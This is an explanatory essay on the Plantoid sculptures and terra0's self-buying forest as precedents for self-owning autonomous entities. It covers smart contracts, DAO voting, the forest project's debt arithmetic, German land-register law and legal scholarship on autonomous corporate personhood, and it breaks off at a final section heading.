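# Plantoid and terra0 as precedents for self-owning autonomous entities

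## What self-ownership means, shown on the Plantoid sculptures

Plantoid and terra0 are two art projects about property that has no human owner. Plantoid is a series of plant-shaped metal sculptures that the legal scholar and artist Primavera De Filippi began in 2014 and first showed in 2015. Visitors pay the sculptures in cryptocurrency, which is meant to be used to commission more sculptures. terra0, a 2016 project from Berlin, proposed a forest that would sell logging licences and buy itself. Both come up in debates about whether software, including AI systems, could hold assets without belonging to anybody.

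A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no single operator. A wallet is an address on that ledger that holds cryptocurrency. Most wallets have a secret key, and whoever has the key can spend the money. The sender signs each payment with the key, as Franceschet, Colavizza and colleagues (2019) explain in *Crypto art*, and anyone can check the signature. Other wallets are controlled by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers assets by fixed rules. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group or project that uses such programs to handle its money and votes. De Filippi presents each Plantoid as a DAO with a metal body.

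A legal person is a human, company or other entity that the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A Plantoid is not a legal person, as its makers say in STWST's *plantoid*, a statement for a festival workshop.

Control of a Plantoid's money can exist without legal title to it. Control is the practical power to move or use an asset, whatever the law says about who owns it. Legal title is ownership that courts and registries recognise and enforce. Suppose a visitor sends five dollars in bitcoin to a Plantoid's wallet. A thief who copies the wallet's key controls the money but has no title to it. If only a smart contract can release the money, the code has control, but a court asked to name the owner would look among people and companies and might find nobody. In an early review of Plantoid, the arts organisation Furtherfield accurately described the Bitcoin blockchain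 as a database that represents "control of resources", a description that doesn't cover legal title. A self-owning entity would be a thing or system said to own itself and its assets, with no human or company behind it as owner.

### One sculpture, from first donation to offspring

De Filippi described the whole cycle in a 2017 chapter of *Artists Re:Thinking the Blockchain* (edited by Catlow, Garrett and colleagues). The sculpture is made of recycled steel and electronics, has its own Bitcoin wallet, and stands in a gallery or other public place. A visitor who likes it sends it a small sum. Software detects the payment and triggers movement, light and sound. Wood's *Do Plantoids Dream of Electric Arts Council Grants?* (2015) describes prototypes Wood saw at a workshop in Sydney, which performed "a little wiggle and dance" and a noisy light show, with a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board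 computer) running the mechanics. According to CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce* (2015), the leaves also unfurl one by one as the balance grows.

The money then stays in the wallet until the balance reaches a threshold, which varies with the size and form of the sculpture. Okhaos, the art collective that De Filippi founded, suggested "perhaps" $1,000 for the first one. When the balance reaches the threshold, the sculpture gives a display of colour and light, and a call for proposals opens. Anyone, including artists, welders and programmers, may submit a plan for the next Plantoid. The plan must meet conditions that the parent's smart contract records for every descendant. Some of these are physical, such as size or materials. Others set what share of later income goes to funders or to a charity, who may vote, and who decides where the sculpture stands.

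The system has no code for judging the quality of proposals, so the donors choose. Each proposal has its own Bitcoin address, and a donor votes by sending a tiny payment to it. The contract weights each vote by how much the donor has given. If the first Plantoid had reached $1,000 with $600 from one collector and $10 each from forty visitors, the collector alone would have picked the next artist. De Filippi has since criticised this kind of arrangement in other DAOs, objecting in an interview with Meier, *When the Artwork Hires the Artist* (2026), that people who buy enough voting tokens gain significant power over systems that supposedly need no trust.

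After the vote, the contract determines the winner, and that artist receives the full balance minus a royalty. The artist builds the new sculpture and writes its rules within the inherited limits. The new sculpture starts with an empty wallet, and someone finds a place for it.

Code therefore does the detecting, counting and paying. People give the money, invent the designs, pick one, weld it and move it. The code can pay a welder but cannot enforce the work. De Filippi told Meier that it is unclear whether the payment creates a legal contract, who the parties would be, and who could sue if a winner took the money and delivered nothing.

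The winning artist gets a lump sum up front and later a small share of whatever the new sculpture and its descendants collect. Wood gives this royalty as 5 per cent in the first configuration; De Filippi's 2017 chapter uses 1 per cent as its example. De Filippi recommends the arrangement as a "legitimate pyramid scheme" because an artist who earns from every descendant wants other people to copy and remix the work, whereas copyright pays artists for preventing copies. Donors get the little performance and a vote, and the rules may also grant them a dividend from later sculptures. One variant, which Wood calls the COALA Plantoid, passes half of what it accumulates to COALA, a non-profit for research on blockchains and law. De Filippi co-founded COALA and is a director of it, so much of that sculpture's "self-owned" income would have gone to an organisation that the artist helps to run.

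The original design also had a technical gap, because donors paid in bitcoin while the rules sat on Ethereum, a separate blockchain that runs smart contracts. Furtherfield noted at the time that Ethereum contracts could not yet manage Bitcoin balances, and suggested paying in ether, Ethereum's own currency, or using one of the bridging systems that developers had proposed. Until one of those was in place, something outside Ethereum had to read the Bitcoin balance, report the votes and sign the payment to the winner. Signing takes a secret key, which an Ethereum contract cannot keep because anyone can read what it stores. So a person, or a computer that a person had set up, had to hold the key, and anyone who could get at it could have spent the donations without a vote. De Filippi's chapter describes the Plantoid transferring "all of its bitcoins" to the winner but does not explain who or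 what signs the payment.

The present version, as De Filippi described it to Meier, puts more of the process on Ethereum. A donor receives a "seed", which is an NFT, a unique token that a blockchain assigns to one holder at a time. Holders can sell their seeds, with royalties from resales going to the Plantoid, and can vote on proposals for the next sculpture. If donations also arrive in ether and go straight to the contract, nobody needs a separate Bitcoin key, and the code alone can control the money.

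### What has come of it

Plantoids are physical sculptures, and their numbering had reached 16 by 2023. The first, which its makers built from materials found in an abandoned train yard, appeared at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz in 2015. A "mother and daughter" pair danced for visitors at Furtherfield's gallery in London in May and June 2017. Plantoids have also been shown at the Centre Pompidou in Paris and the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

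The newer pieces also make digital art. *Plantoid14* and *Plantoid16*, two sculptures from 2023 that the London gallery Gazelli Art House has offered for sale, generate animated poetry when somebody feeds them cryptocurrency. Plantoid 15 makes videos. In March 2024 the auction house Sotheby's offered one of its seeds under the title *'Bespoke Seedling of an Imagined Future' from Plantoid 15*. The buyer would describe the future they were dreaming of, and generative AI would turn the answer into a video and then an NFT. Sotheby's estimated the lot at $7,000 to $10,000. It lists the lot as closed but doesn't give a sale price or state what share of a winning bid would reach the Plantoid's contract.

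The only published figure for donations is from November 2015, when CoinDesk reported that the first Plantoid had received 0.0105 bitcoin in online tips, worth $3.38. That is about a third of one per cent of the suggested threshold, but the sculpture was then out of public view in Paris, awaiting a public site, and so had few visitors who could donate.

The reproductive cycle is the least documented part of the project. "Daughter" suggests descent, but the caption in the 2017 book doesn't give the sum raised or name a winning artist, and a new sculpture with a higher number could equally be one that De Filippi decided to make. The remarks to Meier suggest that this is true of much of the series. De Filippi wants other people to make new Plantoids, but said of making them in 2026, "I'm often still the one doing that." Some sculptures may have come about through a call, a vote and an automatic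 payment, but none of these accounts records one that did. Until somebody publishes the transactions, the full cycle is best treated as a design that may never have been carried out.

### Keys, code and metal

The makers have claimed self-ownership in strong terms. Okhaos told CoinDesk that a gallery may exhibit a Plantoid but cannot own one, and that "should they decide to leave you cannot stop them", although Plantoid14, which is 58 centimetres tall, has to be carried. Wood wrote that owning a Plantoid would be equivalent to slavery. Bitcoin Magazine's *Plantoids* said that readers could not buy a Plantoid "because it owns itself". It then added, more carefully, that the law gives such an entity no standing, and that Plantoids "could legally own themselves" if legal systems one day recognised DAOs. Under current law, the claim of self-ownership can only be about control, which has to be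 checked separately for the money, the program and the object.

Who controls a Plantoid's money depends on the version. Whoever had the key controlled the early bitcoin, and the makers have not said who that was. De Filippi has a better case for self-ownership when the funds are inside an Ethereum contract. At a talk for Harvard and MIT, she argued that the plant "effectively owns the cryptofunds" because code enforces the contract and no operator can stop it, according to Joho the Blog's *Primavera De Filippi*, a set of admittedly rough live notes. In the terms used here, the contract controls the funds, but the Plantoid has no title to them because it is not a legal person.

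It is harder to say who controls the program. According to De Filippi's 2017 chapter, no single party, not even the creator, can alter or shut down the code once it is on the blockchain. That is true if the contract gives its author no special powers. But developers can also write contracts that let an administrator change the rules, pause payments or withdraw the balance, and only the code of a given Plantoid would show whether its author reserved any such power. Even if nobody can change the contract, the sculpture needs other software to read the blockchain and drive the motors, and the newer ones need an AI model to write the poems. These parts keep failing. De Filippi told Meier that companies shut down and interfaces go out of date, so she is "constantly maintaining the infrastructure" and acts as the Plantoids' "ultimate caretaker and maintainer".

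In the Harvard and MIT talk, she drew a distinction that is a good test for this. Decisional autonomy is the capacity to make a choice unaided, as when a self-driving car picks its route. A system has operational autonomy when nobody maintains its operation at a technical level. The contract on Ethereum plausibly has operational autonomy, but by its maker's account, the Plantoid that a visitor meets in a gallery does not. The Plantoid also has little decisional autonomy, because the donors make the one decision that requires judgment.

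When an audience member asked De Filippi whether she owned the Plantoid on show, she said she owned the physical object but not the code or the smart contract, according to Joho the Blog. If the sculpture broke, she could build another and connect it to the same contract. If it fell on someone, she would probably be liable. Her answer is hard to reconcile with the older statements that nobody can own a Plantoid, and with Furtherfield's reading that the system gives no individual property rights in the sculptures. It is much more consistent with ordinary law, under which a welded object in a gallery normally belongs to whoever made it or has since bought it.

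People seem to have bought Plantoids, although the makers had written in a workshop statement that, unlike traditional art pieces, Plantoids "are not bought or sold". The Zürich gallery Kate Vass showed the fifth one in 2019, and Kate Vass Galerie's *Primavera De Filippi* now lists it as a sculpture and marks it "sold out". Gazelli Art House, which exhibited Plantoid14 in London in 2025, invites enquiries about it and describes it as scrap metal with electronics, copyright the artist.

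Neither gallery publishes its terms, so what a buyer acquires must be partly inferred. The buyer most likely gets title to the steel and electronics, which De Filippi says she owns and so can sell. The Gazelli listing indicates that copyright stays with the artist. The smart contract keeps following its rules, and the cryptocurrency in it does not pass to the buyer unless the code says so or somebody hands over a key. A collector could then lock the sculpture away and cut off its donations, but would have no power over the money it had already raised. The buyer of a seed gets a token, the video or poem that goes with it, and a vote on the next sculpture, but no part of the metal. It is unclear who holds copyright in that video. De Filippi told Meier that a Plantoid cannot legally be an author, and that the donor and the artist both have doubtful claims.

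### A robot that earned its keep

In *Gaka-chu*, a paper about a robot painter, Castelló Ferrer, Berman and colleagues (2022) deny that Plantoid is autonomous even in the narrower, economic sense. They define an economically autonomous robot as one that earns income by producing marketable goods or services and uses that income to buy what it needs to keep operating. They credit Plantoid as an important precedent but argue that it produced no external goods or services and made no consumer choices or purchases autonomously. They add that relying on donations may lead to long waits and deadlocks.

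Their own example is Gaka-chu, an industrial robot arm that takes the day's most popular search term from Google, translates it into Japanese and paints the characters on canvas. Between March and September 2021 it painted four canvases, which sold for ether in online auctions governed by a smart contract. When only one spare canvas was left, software ordered more canvas, paint and brushes from an online art shop. The income also repaid the people who had lent the start-up money. Human assistants shipped the paintings and put the new supplies in place, so Gaka-chu differs from Plantoid only in degree. But the robot's own earnings funded the selling and restocking, and the experiment completed the full cycle from painting to sale to new supplies.

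The first of the three objections has weakened since the engineers wrote it, because a Plantoid that returns a poem or a video for a payment produces something people can resell. Sotheby's estimated that one such video was worth several thousand dollars. The second objection still stands, because a Plantoid's money pays only for its successor, which the donors select, and not for its own repairs. The third was deadlock, and $3.38 against a target of $1,000 is roughly what the engineers were worried about. Seeds that pay a royalty on every resale may bring in more, but only while collectors keep trading them.

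Economic autonomy in the engineers' sense is about how a machine earns and spends, not directly about who owns it. A robot could have a lot of it and still belong to a company like any other piece of equipment.

De Filippi answered the charge of dependence well before the engineers made it. A Plantoid cannot reproduce alone, she told Verbist (2017) in the interview *Primavera De Filippi*, but neither can many plants, which rely on butterflies or bees to carry their pollen. On this view, people are the Plantoid's pollinators, and its need for them is no more a defect than an orchid's need for insects. The comparison fits the donors rather well, since they come for the display and the money they leave helps produce the next generation, whether or not they care about it.

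The plant analogy works less well for everybody else involved. People choose between designs for the next Plantoid, build it from scrap and mend the old one, which bees don't do for flowers. A plant grows and repairs itself through its own cells, while a Plantoid relies on people for both, very often the same person who started the series. In the interview with Verbist, De Filippi described the dream project as an art piece that could reproduce "untethered from me or any other artist". Nine years later she told Meier that actual autonomy was "an ongoing process" and, for now, "an aspiration".

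## How terra0's forest was meant to buy itself, and who owns the forest now

A Plantoid's money can be held in a contract that nobody else controls, but no blockchain can transfer land. In Germany, a forest changes hands only when an official enters the new owner in a public register. The white paper *terra0* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, May 2016) nevertheless proposed giving a forest an income and ownership of its own land. Paul Seidler and Paul Kolling started the project as a class assignment on "nature" at the Berlin University of the Arts, as they told Garutti in *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?*, and Max Hampshire joined shortly before the paper came out.

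### The design

The founders first buy a piece of woodland. They then sign it over to a "non-human actor" (NHA), the white paper's name for the party that represents the forest in its smart contract. The NHA has no money, so it pays with debt. The founders receive terra0 tokens, which the contract is meant to buy back later. According to the white paper, the forest owns itself from then on but owes the founders its whole price, so "buying itself" means paying off that debt.

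The paper also describes a version in which the public lends the money. One contract sells terra0 tokens for ether during a fixed period and passes the proceeds to the founders, who use the funds to set up the project. A second contract then runs the forest and buys the tokens back.

The income comes from selling wood. A program on an ordinary server downloads satellite pictures of the property and estimates the number, age and condition of the trees. Every six months an oracle, a service that copies outside data onto a blockchain, passes the results to the contract. The contract calculates how much wood it can sell without shrinking the tree population and offers that amount as "woodtokens", which entitle the buyer to harvest an agreed quantity. Buyers fell and remove the trees themselves, an existing arrangement in German forestry, so the contract doesn't have to hire loggers.

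Once the contract has received enough ether, lenders can sell their terra0 tokens back to it. The terra0 paper describes the forest as "the sole shareholder of its own economic unit" once the contract has bought the last token. Further income can go towards buying more land.

People still control much of the system. The contract gets its information about the trees only from the oracle, so whoever runs the image program could report twice as many trees as there are, and the contract would sell too much wood. In the basic version, the founders also have to adjust the program by hand when the forest expands. The contract also cannot stop a thief from cutting down a tree. According to The Elysian's *A self governing forest by terra0*, Seidler said that people nearly always ask what a self-owning forest would do if that happened. A human owner could sue for damages, but a forest could not unless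 the law treated it as a person or gave somebody the right to sue on its behalf.

### Taxis, file storage and autonomous agents

Seidler and colleagues built on earlier proposals by programmers. Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, imagined taxis that own themselves. A passenger's phone would collect offers from nearby cars, which would set their prices by distance and fuel and save a small profit for bad times. A forest needs less attention than a taxi. Kolling told Garutti that a forest appealed partly because trees gain value with very little human involvement.

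In a 2011 discussion on the forum Bitcointalk about software with its own wallet, the programmer Gregory Maxwell described StorJ, a program that would rent server space and sell file storage, charging users by the day and by the download. To reproduce, StorJ would invite people to offer a script for moving it to a new host. This resembles Plantoid's call for proposals, but instead of relying on a vote by donors, StorJ would require anyone making an offer to put up more than the full cost of the new copy, on terms that made cheating unprofitable.

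The third source is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In 2013 he asked whether a company could keep its workers and replace its management with code. A year later he described autonomous agents that could run without any human knowing they existed.

The paper draws seven criteria for an autonomous agent from these proposals. Four come from the Bitcointalk discussion: the agent earns enough to maintain itself, has an adaptive feedback system, can replicate, and deals with people as a peer rather than a tool. The other three come from Buterin: it behaves much like a simple organism, adapts to its environment, and evolves new ways to survive.

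The satellite design is the simplest of three levels, and by the authors' count it meets three of the seven criteria (income, feedback and dealing with people as a peer). At the middle level, the contract does all the calculations itself, takes prices from databases and learns which trees are most profitable, so it also meets the criteria of organism-like behaviour and adaptation. At the highest level, the contract is indistinguishable from a fully developed AI. It replicates and evolves by setting up independent copies of itself with different settings.

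The middle level doesn't fit the paper's technical section. A contract on Ethereum cannot look up an outside database, which is why the basic design has an oracle. The authors also saw no way to run the image analysis inside a contract, so somebody would still have to supply the data. Seidler later told Garutti that the ideas about AI behind these levels came more from science fiction than from the state of the field.

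### Thirty-three years, or never

The first criterion requires the forest to cover its own costs. Seidler and colleagues assume that a medium-old spruce forest costs about €1 per square metre, or €10,000 per hectare. One hectare produces up to 10 cubic metres of wood a year, which sells for €30 per cubic metre. At the maximum income of €300 a year, the forest would take about 33 years to earn back its purchase price. A bigger forest would take just as long, because its price and income both rise in proportion to its area.

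The authors point out that they have ignored the rising value of the ageing trees, which would help. They also leave out interest and running costs, which would hurt a lot. Interest belongs in the sum because the lenders were to receive "a small profit", as Seidler told Garutti. If the lenders charge a yearly rate r and the whole €300 goes to them, the number of years until the debt is gone is

n = −ln(1 − 10,000r / 300) / ln(1 + r)

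At 2 per cent, the first year's interest is €200, so only €100 of the income reduces the debt, and repayment takes about 55 years. At 3 per cent, the interest is €300, the forest's entire income, so the debt never shrinks. These figures follow from the white paper's prices but do not appear in it. If running costs (satellite pictures, oracle fees and taxes) came to €100 per hectare, the forest could never repay even a loan at 2 per cent.

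terra0's first trial ran into the running costs straight away. The group had free use of 0.1 hectares of woodland about 30 kilometres east of Berlin, with roughly 100 conifers, according to a history of the project by Weird Economies. They tried counting the trees by hand and with drones, then chose satellite pictures because these took the least work. But the wood couldn't pay for the pictures, even at one inventory a year, and nobody wanted to buy such small quantities. At the white paper's prices, the plot would have grown about €30 worth of wood a year. A large forest would spread the cost of the pictures over many more trees, so the trial doesn't sink the design. The 3 per cent ceiling applies at any size.

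### Signing land over to nobody

The white paper's legal argument is that smart contracts allow non-human actors, for the first time, to "administer capital and therefore to claim the right to property." This doesn't follow, because administering capital means controlling it, and control doesn't confer legal title.

Kolling told Garutti that he and Seidler had never studied law, but had read that being a person and being able to own things were closely linked. They "turned it around", reasoning that if technology let a thing own something, the law might have to treat it as a person. Ecosystems that have become legal persons, such as the Whanganui River in New Zealand, did so because lawmakers gave them that status, not because they had acquired assets.

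The NHA cannot acquire land under German law. Under section 873 of the German Civil Code, ownership of land passes only when both sides agree to the transfer and the land registry records it. Section 925 requires both sides to declare that agreement before a notary, in person or through representatives. The register lists owners as human beings or organisations with legal capacity, such as companies or registered associations. The NHA is neither, so it cannot make the declaration, and nobody can make it on the NHA's behalf because a representative has to act for somebody who can hold rights.

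If the founders had bought a forest and "signed it over" to the NHA, they would therefore have remained its legal owners. If they then sold the land to a sawmill, the sawmill would get good title once the registry recorded it as the owner, and the contract would keep selling woodtokens for trees that the token buyers had no right to cut. Those buyers might have a claim against the founders, but the forest would have no claim against anyone.

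The terra0 paper puts "owner" in inverted commas when it applies the word to the contract, and it describes the project as starting in a "legal grey area". In September 2016 Hampshire said the group needed advice on "giving property to an non-human entity", according to the Institute of Network Cultures' *Terra0*. Ownership would also have brought duties. As Kolling told Garutti, German forest owners have to let the public in and maintain the paths, and a contract on Ethereum can't do either.

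### Smaller experiments

The terra0 group could not afford to buy a forest and hire lawyers, so it tested parts of the idea separately. Kolling and Seidler described the results to the artist Simon Denny in Outland's *Simon Denny & terra0*.

Flowertokens (2018) tested whether a digital token could track a living thing as it changed. The group planted 100 dahlias in a Berlin co-working space and gave each flower a token that people could buy and trade. A camera photographed the plants, and software updated the tokens as the flowers grew. In 2021 collectors rediscovered the tokens as early NFTs and paid high prices for them. By then, the tokens came with time-lapse videos of the flowers.

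In Premna Daemon, from the same year, a bonsai tree with sensors and a wallet paid for its own care, unlike a Plantoid. It was exhibited at the Schinkel Pavillon in Berlin, where visitors could donate ether but got nothing in return. When the tree needed water, light or pruning, it sent a little ether to the host institution, whose staff then did the work. The tree still depended on donations and on the institution keeping its promise.

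terra0 then tried to get a plant recognised in law, this time in the United States. The group first planned a tree in New York whose company would lease the land under it, with the human owners handing back their shares so that the company could run without them, as Weird Economies described before the event. The version that terra0 did plant is in Pittsburgh. *A tree; a corporation; a person* (2022) is a black gum tree on land donated by a community college. It is the one living member of the Pittsburgh Lobby for Tree Personhood, a non-profit organisation, and its "de facto owner", according to the Carnegie Museum of Art, which commissioned the work for an exhibition. The museum waters, prunes and insures the tree and is to receive a yearly "certificate of care" as an NFT.

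The qualification "de facto" matters because a tree cannot legally own an organisation. Kolling told Outland that the lobby group would campaign for a court to recognise the tree as a person. If it won, the group would become a limited liability company with the tree as its only owner and only board member. No such ruling is known. Under this plan, the Pittsburgh tree would have to become a person before it could own the organisation, whereas in the 2016 argument ownership was supposed to lead to personhood.

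### The association that owns the forest

In 2023 the group returned to the idea of a whole forest in Germany, working with the Berlin arts foundation LAS. In *Should GnosisDAO co-fund a community owned forest / land art project (terra0)?*, Kolling, Seidler and colleagues (2023) asked GnosisDAO, a DAO that funds projects on the Gnosis blockchain, for €195,000 towards a budget of €1,071,000. They planned to use €175,000 of the grant to buy 10 to 20 hectares near Berlin, but the proposal failed in GnosisDAO's vote.

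Timber sales were no longer meant to pay for anything. At the white paper's prices, timber from 20 hectares would bring in €6,000 a year, so covering that budget would take almost 180 years.

In the request, the group also proposed a solution to the land-register problem. They wrote that the DAO needed "a legal structure to hold and administer property" and suggested a Verein, a German association that becomes a legal person when a court registers it. Except for the seven registered members that a new Verein needs, anyone with a membership token would count as a member without proving their identity. The association's rules would treat online votes as a continuous members' meeting.

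LAS and terra0 went ahead without GnosisDAO's money and launched the project as Autonomous Forest in November 2025. The forest consists of two plots, mainly of birch and alder, at Reesdorf, a village south-west of Berlin, according to LAS Art Foundation's *Autonomous Forest* (2025). The association Autonomous Forest e.V. legally owns it, according to Peaster's *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* (2025).

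Supporters buy NFTs for 0.08 to 0.1 ether each. Each NFT corresponds to a patch of forest about 9.5 by 12.4 metres, but the buyer doesn't own the patch. To vote in the Community Council, the DAO side of the project, a holder has to "stake" the NFT, which means locking it so that it can't be sold while it is staked. The association's board has to carry out the council's decisions if they are lawful and fit the project's principles.

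The association's ordinary members are a smaller group who identify themselves, pay €50 a year, attend meetings and oversee the board. Token holders can instruct the board, but LAS Art Foundation gives the ordinary members the power to appoint it. This is quite different from the 2023 plan, in which an anonymous token holder would have been a full member of the Verein. It also adds a human check on the smart contract. If someone bought most of the NFTs and voted to sell the forest to a developer, the contract would count the votes correctly, but the board could refuse to sell.

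terra0's purpose has changed as much as its structure. Kolling told Outland that selling logging licences had been "an exploitative creation of value similar to conventional forestry", and the group wanted to pay for stewardship instead. Peaster describes the new aim as removing a forest from economic logic altogether. That seems fair for the timber, but the project still depends on a market, with demand from collectors replacing demand for wood. It raises money for more land by selling NFTs, and holders can resell the ones they haven't staked.

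Its motto is "for all, owned by none", but legally the association owns the forest. In the 2023 discussion with GnosisDAO's members, terra0 said a legal body with strict rules against exploiting the forest was "the closest we can get" to non-ownership in Germany at the time. An association comes fairly close in one respect, because its members have no shares in its property that they could sell. If it has charitable status, German tax law also keeps its assets tied to charitable purposes even after it dissolves.

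Kolling and colleagues also planned a more radical later stage, in which the voting tokens would gradually lose their force until human influence reached zero. People would remain only as representatives who kept the legal body in existence. The group hoped that some jurisdiction would recognise non-human persons by then, but did not explain what would make decisions once the votes had gone. Human influence cannot reach zero in a Verein, because a Verein must have a board, and under section 73 of the Civil Code a court has to withdraw its legal capacity if it falls below three members. The remaining "representatives" would have the legal power to sign contracts and sell land, regardless of the token votes.

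German law has a legal person with no members, the foundation (*Stiftung*). It has a board and a purpose fixed by its founder, and the state supervises it. In legal form, it is closer to a forest without owners than an association is. terra0 considered foundations and decided against them. In 2023 the group had complained that the bodies managing conservation land were opaque, and that in Germany these were mostly foundations with "really mixed results". The group wanted a structure that outsiders could join and vote in.

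Seidler discussed these choices in a July 2026 talk at DWeb Camp, a gathering for people working on decentralised technology. In the abstract of *Building a DAO Within German Law* (2026), Seidler presents the association as a model that other projects could use, including "as a digital organization without blockchain".

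## How legal scholars use the two projects

Plantoid and terra0 are precedents in the everyday sense of earlier examples to reason from, not in the usual legal sense of court rulings that later courts follow. No court or registry is known to have ruled on whether a Plantoid or a terra0 forest can own anything. The association that legally owns the Autonomous Forest, as Peaster reports, is an ordinary German owner, so its registration did not settle any question about self-ownership.

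The projects are therefore only as persuasive as the arguments that scholars base on them. Carla Reyes, a law professor at Southern Methodist University in Texas, and De Filippi herself wrote much of the legal scholarship that mentions Plantoid.

### Art that owns money

Reyes's *Conceptualizing Cryptolaw* (2017) opens with a Plantoid shown in December 2015 at a Sydney workshop run by COALA, the non-profit that De Filippi co-founded. Reyes writes that donors send bitcoin to "a wallet owned by the Plantoid itself". She infers that technology which lets art "autonomously own assets and reproduce" could change many traditional structures, and asks whether it could change law too. She answers with "crypto-legal structures", legal rules that take effect through code on a blockchain.

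Reyes introduces this argument with Plantoid but relies on it little. She also points to Sweden's efforts to move land records to a blockchain and Delaware's to let companies issue shares on one. She then treats code as a foreign legal system and uses comparative law to predict what would happen if lawmakers borrowed from it. None of this requires the sculpture to own anything. As the Swedish example shows, changing how land records are stored doesn't change whom the law accepts as an owner.

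The opening scene is weak evidence that art can own assets. "Owned" can only mean "controlled" here, and even control is doubtful for the bitcoin version. The Ethereum version supports at most the narrower claim that code can hold money that no person has the power to spend.

De Filippi went further in her talk for Harvard and MIT. According to Joho the Blog, she listed reasons for making autonomous devices legal persons: they could own assets, make contracts, sue and be sued, and have limited liability. She argued that a blockchain achieves this "without having to declare the robot to be a legal person". That claim is too strong for most of her list, because a smart contract can hold money and pay it out automatically but cannot bring a lawsuit or shield anyone from one. She conceded part of this in the same talk, saying that a Plantoid cannot sue for breach of contract unless the legal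 system recognises it as a person.

She also asked how to enforce the law against agents "that cannot be stopped and whose property cannot be seized". Plantoid is the more useful project for lawyers studying this question. A court can freeze a company's account by ordering its bank to do so, but a contract on Ethereum has no bank. The court could still order a gallery to unplug the sculpture, which would cut off most of its donations. It might also take action against the artist. De Filippi said that if the contract were funding terrorism, she would not be its owner, and the sculpture would only be reacting to donations. An audience member objected that the sculpture reacts in order to attract more donations. De Filippi replied that this would be up to the judge.

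De Filippi's art and scholarship are hard to separate. She told Verbist that Plantoid exemplified the opportunities and legal concerns she studies. The Institute of Network Cultures reported on a talk in which she presented research on blockchain governance as inspired by the sculpture. She wrote *Blockchain and the Law* (2018) with Aaron Wright, and Outland's *Brian L. Frye & Primavera de Filippi* describes Plantoid as her earlier approach to similar questions. Plantoid is a legitimate demonstration for her to cite, but it can't independently confirm her theory of autonomous entities, because she designed it to illustrate that theory and still keeps it running.

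### Plantoid among automated businesses

Reyes (2021) makes substantive use of Plantoid in *Autonomous Business Reality*. She criticizes lawyers for writing about automated businesses as though they were all alike, so she maps thirteen examples by how far machines do the routine work (operational automation) and how far they replace the people who run the business (managerial automation). She derives five categories from the map and adds a sixth for businesses that need no human help after launch.

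| Group | Category | Example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Plus | Primarily Operationally Automated | Amazon's warehouses | Run the company at every level |
| Traditional Plus | Managerial Automation Light | Uber | Run the company, without taxi dispatchers |
| Distributed Business Entities | Autonomous Mediating Hierarchy | The DAO, a 2016 investment fund | Vote, as owners, on each investment |
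| Distributed Business Entities | Mostly Autonomous | Plantoid | Choose and build each new sculpture |
| Autonomous Entities | Fully Autonomous | Metronome, a cryptocurrency whose code sells its tokens | Update the code |
| Autonomous Entities | Algorithmic Entities | None in 2021 | Nothing after launch |

Reyes ranks Plantoid above The DAO because "ownership itself is automated". She suggests that businesses in Plantoid's category "might be described as self-owning". terra0 is not among the businesses she describes. She concludes that automation alone doesn't make a business legally exceptional, since ordinary companies automate too. She thinks the more important change is in governance, for instance when code replaces professional managers and the owners run the business directly.

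The placement of Plantoid depends on the claim that no human owns one, for which Reyes cites a *Forbes* article. She cites CoinDesk's 2015 report for the claim that the donations belong to the DAO, but that report relied on what Okhaos said about its own work. Neither source is evidence of legal title. De Filippi had said in 2018 that she owned the physical object, so at least one sculpture has a human owner.

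Plantoid is also hard to distinguish from The DAO. Investors in The DAO voted on which projects to fund, much as Plantoid's donors vote on which artist to fund. The investors hoped for a return, and a Plantoid's rules may also grant its donors a dividend. Reyes notes that The DAO looked a lot like a general partnership, a business whose co-owners are personally liable for its debts even if they never registered it. A court might take the same view of a Plantoid that paid dividends to donors with votes, which would make those donors the owners of a sculpture that supposedly has none.

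Two other businesses on the map made sure they could legally own property. Dash, a cryptocurrency, set up a trust in New Zealand that owns the company employing its core developers, which lets the network hold trademarks and patents. dOrg, a cooperative of software developers, registered as a limited liability company in Vermont. Plantoid ranks above both for automation but has less legal capacity than either, so the taxonomy is a poor guide to what a business can own, though it is a good guide to how much of the business runs on code.

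### A company with no people

Reyes's *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021) starts with a story from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's *Rights, Persons and Organizations* (1986). Rupert Personless and some partners set up a corporation to make small widgets. It grows, hires workers and sells shares to the public. The founders retire, and professional managers take over. Eventually, the Personless Corporation buys back all its shares, dismisses all its employees and hands management to computers, which leaves it with no owners or staff.

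Dan-Cohen argued that very little would change in law. The corporation could still enforce its contracts and property rights, and would still have to keep its promises. In the story it also gives to charity and supports political candidates. He suggested thinking of organisations as intelligent machines, because calling them persons makes it easy to ignore how they work. Reyes notes that later writers on corporate rights often set the story aside as implausible. She replies that blockchains and machine learning allow "nearly real-life versions" of it, and a footnote gives Plantoid as an example of a business that has eliminated its owners.

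The comparison is less close than it looks, because the Personless Corporation was a legal person from the day it was incorporated. It owned its factories before the people left and still owned them afterwards. A Plantoid has never been a legal person. If its owner gave it up, in most legal systems it would be an abandoned sculpture that somebody else could claim. Dan-Cohen's story is about whether a legal person needs people, whereas the problem for Plantoid is how to become a legal person.

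In *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Reyes proposes that automated companies' rights should depend on how they work and what people use them for. Companies that use AI only as a tool would keep "restricted personhood", the limited set of rights that American companies have now. Distributed Business Entities, the group that includes Plantoid, have a strong case for "full personhood", with more rights than ordinary companies, because people act together through them. Autonomous Entities might get "limited personhood", to protect people from the company and stop people from abusing the corporate form.

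Plantoid fits poorly in the category Reyes gives it. She argues for fuller rights only for entities that have met all the legal formalities of a corporation, and a Plantoid has met none. Her argument also depends on people acting through the entity, but she put Plantoid in this category because it had no human owners. In her summary, she describes Autonomous Entities as "not controlled or perhaps not even owned by humans", which is much closer to what the makers say about Plantoid. Treating the donors as the people who act through a Plantoid would weaken the claim that it owns itself, because the more its rights come from its donors, the more they look like its members.

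### The forest and the river

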